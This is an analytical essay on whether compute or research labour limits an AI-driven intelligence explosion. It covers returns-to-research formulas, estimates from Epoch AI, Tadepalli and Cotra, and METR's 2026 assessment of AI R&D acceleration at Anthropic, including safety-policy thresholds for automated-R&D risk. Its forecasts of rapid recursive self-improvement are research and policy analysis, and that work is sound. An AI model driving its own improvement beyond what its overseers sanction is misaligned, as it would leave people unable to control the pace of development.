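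He argues from history that near-frontier experiments have become much scarcer over the past ten years, since the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This counts against an elasticity near zero. However, the measured progress partly reflects old algorithms used in larger runs, so the pace of new discoveries could still have slowed.

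Davidson concluded that compute probably wouldn't stop a software intelligence explosion in its early stages but might well stop it later. He gave a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarises work by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, is more doubtful. Like Hanson, it notes that hardware and software have historically progressed at similar rates, and it warns that software research may become harder once hardware stops improving. Better software elsewhere may also not reduce the amount of compute that experiments need. Epoch AI thinks accelerating growth is much easier to achieve if AI automates research while the stock of chips keeps growing.

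### Returns to research effort

Even if compute were no obstacle, more researchers might not keep progress going, because good ideas tend to get harder to find. Economists describe this with a formula for the growth rate of efficiency:

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, and E here is research effort. θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall speed. λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps at any one time, allowing for people who duplicate each other's work. β (beta) measures how quickly progress gets harder as software improves. The returns to research effort, r, are λ/β. Each time the total research done doubles, software efficiency doubles roughly r times.

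Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed set of chips. If their software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so E grows in step with A. Progress then keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. If r is 2, for example, doubling the total research quadruples efficiency, which gives the laboratory four times as many researchers. If r is 0.5, the same doubling raises efficiency by only about 41 per cent.

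| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | How researchers measured effort | r if only labour grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | 0.25 to 0.32 | not given | research effort across the economy | not calculated |
| Stockfish chess program | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | tests of proposed changes | not calculated |
| Reinforcement learning | about 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 | published research | 0.4 |
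| Computer vision | about 1.3 | 0.73 to 2.09 | published research | 0.4 |
| Language models | about 1.9 | 1.07 to 3.21 | published research | 0.6 |
| OpenAI since late 2022 | about 1 | not given | staff and compute | 0.3 |

The three estimates based on published research come from Ho and Whitfill, and the ranges given for them are 90 per cent intervals. Two of these ranges include values both above and below 1. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they were in effect fitting the formula to a single data point. Counting papers in one field also leaves out ideas from others. For example, language models use "residual connections", a design feature that owes a lot to work on computer vision.

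One estimate for OpenAI compares growth in efficiency with growth in staff and compute, with compute given two thirds of the weight. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency had grown by about 1.1 a year, compute by 1.3 and staff by 0.85. The weighted growth in inputs is about 1.15, so r, the ratio of efficiency growth to input growth, is 0.96. The estimate leaves out academic research, which would probably raise it because university staff and compute have grown more slowly.

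Epoch AI trusts the chess estimate most because its data are so detailed. The developers of the chess program Stockfish test each proposed change and record how much it improves play. But these tests are experiments, so the estimate shows what happens when the number of experiments grows, which a shortage of compute might prevent.

Compute also grew during past AI research, while the question here is what labour could do alone. Ho and Whitfill considered the case where σ is 1 and compute has a two-thirds share. Doubling labour then raises research output by only a third as much, on a logarithmic scale, as doubling both inputs, so every estimate of r must be divided by three. The last column shows the results, and every central estimate is well below 1. If σ is below 1, labour helps even less in the long run.

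An r below 1 still allows a large burst of progress. If σ is 1 and compute has a two-thirds share, a ten-thousandfold increase in labour would raise research output about 22-fold. Progress would then slow as ideas got harder to find, but the burst could be enough to reach human-level AI if it is only a few years of ordinary progress away. If σ is 0.5, research output would rise at most 1.5-fold.

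### Ten times faster in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's estimates to work out how quickly progress might accelerate after AI takes over all AI research. They averaged the estimates for the three fields, which gave 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, the growth rate of efficiency under full automation is proportional to A^(1.40 − 1.01), or A^0.39.

Each doubling of efficiency therefore makes progress 2^0.39, or 1.31, times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. The first doubling takes an estimated 4.5 months at today's pace, the second about 3.4 months and the third about 2.6. Chan and colleagues rounded up to nine doublings, which take about 17 months in all. After that, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take five weeks.

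This calculation assumes that neither compute nor data limits progress. If only a third of the benefit of research effort comes from labour, λ falls to 0.47 and each doubling takes about 46 per cent longer than the one before. The ninth doubling would then take more than seven years, compared with about two weeks in the original calculation. Both versions start from today's pace and leave out any burst of progress when the AI researchers first arrive.

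Chan and colleagues say past estimates of r may be too high, because researchers had more and more compute while making their discoveries, or too low, because most estimates leave out progress in the later stages of training and in the tools that models use. Smarter AI researchers could be worth more than a larger number of ordinary ones. The formula also ignores serial time.

### Is AI already improving itself fast enough?

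Cunningham and colleagues ask how useful today's AI would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more compute or human staff. They measure AI ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Algorithms have been improving about threefold a year while research effort has also grown about threefold, so r, the ratio of the two growth rates, is roughly 1. A threefold improvement in algorithms adds about seven points to the index. For the next threefold improvement to come just as quickly, those seven points have to triple research effort without new chips or staff, which means about 15 per cent more research effort per point.

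Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Anthropic's staff have reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. If all of that gain came from the 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent, compounding. The same 16-point improvement would have had to make research more than nine times as productive to reach the threshold.

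Cunningham and colleagues think that fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Self-reports are unreliable, and faster coding doesn't speed up the trial runs the code is written for. But the benefit per point seems to be rising, since better models can take over more kinds of work. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

METR tested more directly what extra AI labour can do by having AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars had been spent on a run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agents' result comes from a single run, so it's weak evidence about AI in general, but it suggests that AI researchers can exhaust the improvements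 they know how to find while a laboratory still has plenty of AI labour available.

AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the training process. Suppose that two steps each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if it makes that step free, the total cost falls by only half. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts it can, and further gains then depend on progress in the rest.

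They also distinguish the narrow skills needed to improve algorithms from the broad skills needed for most other work. AI might keep getting better at speeding up training but improve slowly at jobs where success is harder to check. A company could therefore have a working feedback loop in its AI research and still be some way from human-level AI.

### More AI researchers or better ones?

Most of these models treat a large number of mediocre researchers as equivalent to a smaller number of excellent ones. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out the odd implication that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

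Tadepalli's model divides AI research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. If only efficiency improves, human researchers become the bottleneck on the tasks that AI can't do. If only capability improves, an AI company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. Progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough.

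Tadepalli combined several measures of how quickly the compute needed for a given result has fallen, focusing mainly on the compute needed to run models, and estimated that efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year. AI companies' staff grew about 2.4-fold a year, so the estimated returns on efficiency are just above 1, at 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

The capability estimate uses METR's time horizons. Tadepalli used the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs people. The estimate counts less than half of the growth in time horizons, because the rest came from more training compute. Even so, the returns on capability are 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

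Tadepalli then drew random values for all the uncertain numbers 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion. In another 37 per cent, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of draws, and uncertainty about how fast it is improving accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty in the outcome.

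If Tadepalli is right, faster growth in time horizons is weaker evidence than it seems about whether progress can continue on fixed hardware. A company also needs its AI to need less compute to run, so that the same chips can supply more research labour.

The model leaves out experiment compute, as Tadepalli acknowledges, so the 49 per cent figure assumes that AI researchers never have to compete for trial runs. If we divide the efficiency returns by three, as Ho and Whitfill did for a two-thirds compute share, even the top of the interval falls to 0.84. Accounting for the chips that experiments need therefore changes the result from roughly even odds to a fairly clear no.

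### Testing the trade-off directly

All of these estimates use records of what companies bought and discovered while staff, compute and training runs were growing together. Ho and Whitfill suggest experiments instead. A company could randomly give some research teams more compute than others and compare what they achieve. Researchers could also test many new algorithms in training runs of several sizes, to see how often the ones that do best in small runs also do best in large ones.

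Both tests would be expensive. The second needs enough compute for training runs at the scale of the leading models, which very few organisations have. Cunningham and colleagues suggest making the first cheaper by using AI agents instead of human teams. If ten times as many agents achieved little more on the same chips, while ten times the chips helped the original number of agents a lot, that would be much better evidence of a compute bottleneck than 27 observations from four companies.

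## Which input are today's AI companies short of?

Nobody has published such an experiment, but the leading AI companies have been running a rough version of it. In 2026 they added AI labour much faster than they added chips. If only a shortage of chips were limiting progress, the extra labour should have made little difference to how fast their models improved.

### Where the chips go

Company budgets offer a first hint. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. It compared reports of what OpenAI paid for computing, nearly all of it rented, with its own estimate of what the final runs cost for models released between April 2024 and March 2025. The other nine tenths was found by subtraction.

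OpenAI could have made its final training runs up to ten times larger by cancelling everything else. It didn't, so its managers presumably thought that learning how to train a model was worth more than training a bigger one. They also had other reasons, such as the fact that a larger model costs more to run for customers.

GPT-5 fits the same pattern. Epoch AI thinks its final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI's research compute budget was growing from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI had not yet worked out how to make good use of much more compute in post-training. Doing so would have taken more time, and OpenAI probably chose not to wait because competitors were close behind. So OpenAI had more chips than ever but made its final run smaller, partly because it lacked knowledge that comes from experiments. But the extra work would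 have needed more compute as well as more time, so this example doesn't cleanly separate a shortage of knowledge from a shortage of compute.

Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI says is roughly triple its 2025 budget. *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's compute spending at $433 million in 2023 and its current yearly rate at about 90 times that. Both Anthropic and Google rent chips from SpaceX, a rival in AI. Much of the demand for chips comes from customers, and a chip serving customers can't run experiments at the same time. A company can therefore have a long queue of untested ideas even while its stock of chips is growing fast.

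A company can spend heavily on chips without chips being its binding constraint. A well-run company moves money between staff and chips until an extra dollar does about as much good spent on either, so its accounts can't show which is scarcer. The binding constraints may be things it can't buy quickly at any price, such as a data centre that takes three years to build, a researcher with unusually good judgement, or the result of a run that ends next month.

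### What researchers expected from extra labour

Before 2026, researchers could only guess what a large increase in AI labour would do. Owen's 2024 interviewees expected AI to help most with coding and debugging, but disagreed substantially about when it would take over the rest of their work. Forethought's interviewees imagined having 900 times as much research labour, and expected experiments to become the main limit.

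Labour has so far increased far less than 900-fold, so Forethought's interviewees could be right about the eventual limit even if that increase has already sped things up a lot.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much of its research AI now does. It grades each kind of work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works entirely on its own. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a short instruction while a person supervises. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work involved AI at least as a collaborator, but no area Anthropic measured had reached AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

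These figures describe who does the work, so a company could hand over a quarter of its research to AI without getting more done. Output is harder to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

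Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, examined how much more research gets done when researchers produce eight times as much code. Coding is only part of the job, so the result depends on how much it contributes. If code accounts for a third of a researcher's contribution (an invented weight) and combines with everything else as in the formula with an elasticity of 1, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3), or twice the research. If code accounts for half, it gives 2.8 times the research. Kwa tried several standard economic models and found a gain of more than twofold from coding agents in all of them, assuming each line of code is as good and as concise as before. That is a big assumption for AI-written code, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

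Anthropic's staff give much higher estimates. In informal polls on the company's chat system in October 2026, people using its best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and a company doesn't speed up 12-fold just because its employees do their own tasks 12 times as fast, since they may all still have to wait for the same training run.

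### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether all this labour has produced results is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the analysis.

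*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's description of what Anthropic showed it. Anthropic shared test scores for unreleased models, historical records of its algorithms' efficiency, and figures for training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

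METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate is a judgement based on everything METR saw. The measurement supporting it uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

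The estimated acceleration depends on which models the calculation includes. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic earlier published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. Three of these finished training between July and October 2026. Someone who looks only at public models could reasonably miss much of the acceleration.

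But METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other companies do. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, depending on how it did the analysis.

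### Ruling out faster growth in compute

Training compute grows every year, so it can explain why progress sped up only if it began to grow faster. If compute grew fourfold a year both before and after October 2025, it would have added about the same amount to progress in each period, and the extra progress must have come from something else.

METR had Anthropic's internal figures for training compute, which outsiders can't check, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Epoch AI's public estimates support this, since they show Anthropic's total spending on compute growing about fourfold a year since 2023. Outsiders can't tell from either source whether the company moved chips from other uses to experiments in the past year. If it did, some of the acceleration would be due to more trials rather than more labour.

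METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration comes from using AI in research. Taken literally, this means Anthropic would be improving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, instead of 2 times. METR also thought other causes probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025.

Reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length, are the obvious candidate for one of these causes. In April 2026 Epoch AI found signs of acceleration in three of the four measures of AI ability it examined. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

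That matters because METR's comparison period includes both kinds of model. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so it had none for roughly the first 11 of the 19 months. If its models had followed Epoch AI's general trends of 6 points a year without reasoning and 14 points with it, they would have averaged 9.4 points a year over the whole period. Continuing at 14 points a year after October 2025 would then look like a 1.5-fold acceleration, even if AI had done no research.

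A one-off jump of five points in February 2025 would have the opposite effect, raising the earlier average to 12.5 points a year and shrinking the apparent acceleration to 1.1. Reasoning could therefore explain a fair amount of METR's 1.9, or very little. METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

The full document had better evidence than the public index, but Anthropic removed most of it from the published version. METR says that much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. So even readers of the full document would not have found a single number that settled how much AI had contributed.

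### How much labour would double the pace?

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the study, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the doubling means AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from both training compute and better algorithms, and she assumes that only algorithmic progress has sped up.

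Suppose training compute and algorithms had each been supplying half of all progress, on a logarithmic scale. If total progress doubles while compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to supply three times as much as before. If algorithms had been supplying two thirds, they have to supply 2.5 times as much. Cotra rounds this to between two and three to allow for uncertainty about the doubling and its cause.

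Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that their elasticity of substitution is 1, so algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times as fast would then require four to nine times the labour. She guesses that today it would take nearer ten times the labour, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

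The tenfold figure is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, and Cotra finds the agreement surprising. The agreement should add only a little confidence, because the staff's figure comes from quick polls and the tenfold figure could change severalfold with small changes to the assumptions, as the next table shows. Every row assumes that algorithms had been supplying half of all progress and that extra labour caused the whole acceleration. The last column uses an elasticity of 0.5, at which unlimited labour can only double the pace of research. The figures leave out Cotra's adjustment for ideas getting harder to find.

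| Overall progress, compared with before | Algorithmic progress needed | Labour needed, equal weights | Labour needed, two-thirds weight on compute | Labour needed if elasticity is 0.5, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 4.1 times | 4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 5.8 times | 9 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times | 27 times | impossible |
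| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times | 125 times | impossible |

If METR's central figure is right, the most pessimistic estimates of how far labour can replace compute are probably wrong. This is the Anthropic study's most useful contribution to the argument about bottlenecks. Under Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate of the elasticity, which was close to zero, more labour could not have sped up progress at all while the number of full-size experiments stayed the same.

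The conclusion is fragile, however. An elasticity of 0.5 is still possible if the true acceleration was 1.4, and it is nearly consistent with METR's own figure of 80 per cent. In that case, other causes had already raised algorithmic progress to 1.4 times its old rate, so labour only had to raise it from 1.4 to 3, a factor of 2.1. That is slightly above the ceiling of 2, but these numbers are too uncertain to distinguish the two.

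AI labour may also have freed up some of the extra compute it needed. Agents can rewrite slow code so that each trial finishes sooner on the same chips, or stop hopeless runs early. In the formulas, this appears as labour replacing compute, even though the laboratory is running more trials. A company could gain a lot this way once, by clearing out waste that its staff never had time to fix, but much less the second time.

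### What a doubling can't show

Anthropic increased its research labour, perhaps tenfold, and its progress perhaps doubled. Whether labour or compute was the binding constraint depends on how much ten times the experiment compute would have increased progress instead, and no company has tried that while keeping its labour fixed.

Cotra's assumptions, which underlie the most dramatic reading of METR's result, suggest that a company would still gain more from increasing its compute than from the same proportional increase in labour. They give the two inputs equal weight in algorithmic progress, so ten times the experiment compute would speed it up as much as ten times the labour. If the company also had ten times as many chips for training, it could train a larger model. Labour is driving the acceleration because AI can multiply it within months, while increasing the supply of chips depends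 on factories.

The constraint may also have moved during the year. Perhaps Anthropic was short of people to write and debug code in 2025, and AI removed that shortage. The pace of its progress would then double, and stop increasing once experiments caused all the remaining delay. In the ten-day research cycle, even instant thinking and coding made rounds only 1.7 times as frequent. We would expect about one doubling from either the end of a labour shortage or the first step of an accelerating loop.

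METR looked for signs of an approaching limit and found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It said that it was not confident in this result and that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. The finding also does not rule out a bottleneck that slows progress, since a laboratory could keep improving all year even if each extra agent helped less than the last.

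The second doubling would be more informative. On Cotra's assumptions, another tenfold increase in labour should again make algorithms improve about three times faster. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same increase would barely speed them up. Anthropic's staff say their productivity doubled over a few months of 2026, which should have raised the pace of algorithmic progress by about 40 per cent if Cotra is right. But three unreleased models are too few to show whether that happened.

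### Reactions to the study

Cotra called the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She also thinks Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation of research is a plausible cause. Anthropic had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the company's mid-July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

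thezvi found the result less surprising than the surprise it caused. Anthropic had already put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the documents for an earlier model, whereas Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. thezvi also cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and automation is plausibly almost complete by the end of that year. Extending a curve from 26 per cent to nearly 100 assumes that the last tasks are no harder to automate than the first, and tasks that need good judgement may well be among the last.

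According to thezvi, the doubling is several months ahead of the timeline in "AI 2027", the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid AI progress. That lead depends on METR's central figure and could disappear if the true acceleration is closer to 1.3.

Anthropic largely accepted METR's findings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote that many of them matched his own, that AI was speeding up the company's research, and that it was hard to say exactly how much. He defended the deletions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that the deletions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his full statement.

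The explanation is plausible, but the missing pages make it harder to learn what limits AI progress. If they really explain how to speed it up, they probably also contain the best available evidence on which input matters. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had reasons to welcome a story of rapid progress, although that story also gave regulators a reason to look more closely.

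The most direct criticism of forecasts of this kind came from outside the companies. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do because their makers need tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong. The forecasts he criticises include "AI 2027" and recent updates from the AI Futures Project's leaders, which also project a singularity fairly soon. He says data from inside OpenAI and Google show that AI handles much shorter tasks in messy real work than on benchmarks. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario or METR's trend had implied.

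Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, so he can't show that its progress did not double. METR's claim was also limited to well-specified tasks, and METR warned that its index might overstate real improvement. Naam and METR could both be right if AI is improving very quickly at work that is easy to check and slowly at the rest. That would count against expecting human-level AI within a year or two, since most intellectual work is not easy to check.

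### Is good judgement the scarce input?

If AI supplies almost unlimited labour but most of it goes to poor ideas, a company's main shortage might be judgement about what to try. AI's own attempts at research are the best evidence on this, because experimenters can give agents enough chips and time and see what still goes wrong.

METR's NanoGPT test comes close to that. Training takes under two minutes, so results come quickly. Volunteers had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps since May 2024. METR had six AI models continue from an already highly optimised version, each with up to $10,000 to spend. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that only two achieved much, with GPT-5.5 improving the speed by about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 by 1.5 per cent. Apparent gains by two older models turned out to be noise. At the human rate of about $2,500 per percentage point, $10,000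 would have bought an improvement of roughly 4 per cent.

The project's maintainer thought about 70 per cent of the agents' ideas were usable, but many weren't very original. The agents could evidently write working code, and their experiments were short and cheap. The agents mostly lacked ideas worth testing. Human contributors also spent most of their time on ideas that failed, but they kept going and occasionally found one that worked.

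This test is hard because 82 earlier steps had already removed the easy gains. Anthropic has since built stronger models, and METR's human cost figure is very uncertain. Other tests can overstate an agent's ability. METR (2026) notes that many benchmarks of AI research don't resemble work at the frontier, so an agent may do well on textbook problems without being able to improve an algorithm that experts have already refined.

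People at Anthropic make up for much of what the models lack. METR's interviewees said that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting them, and McCandlish understood METR to conclude that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. So the doubling came from people choosing the questions and AI doing most of the work of answering them.

Those people can check only so many results in a day. In the toy laboratory, choosing better ideas helped more than doubling the chips. Anthropic can start another 30,000 agents as soon as it has the chips to run them, but it can't as quickly find more people who know which of the agents' ideas deserve a large experiment. People develop that judgement largely by seeing many experiments fail, and AI may have to learn it in the same slow way unless someone works out how to teach it from records of past experiments.
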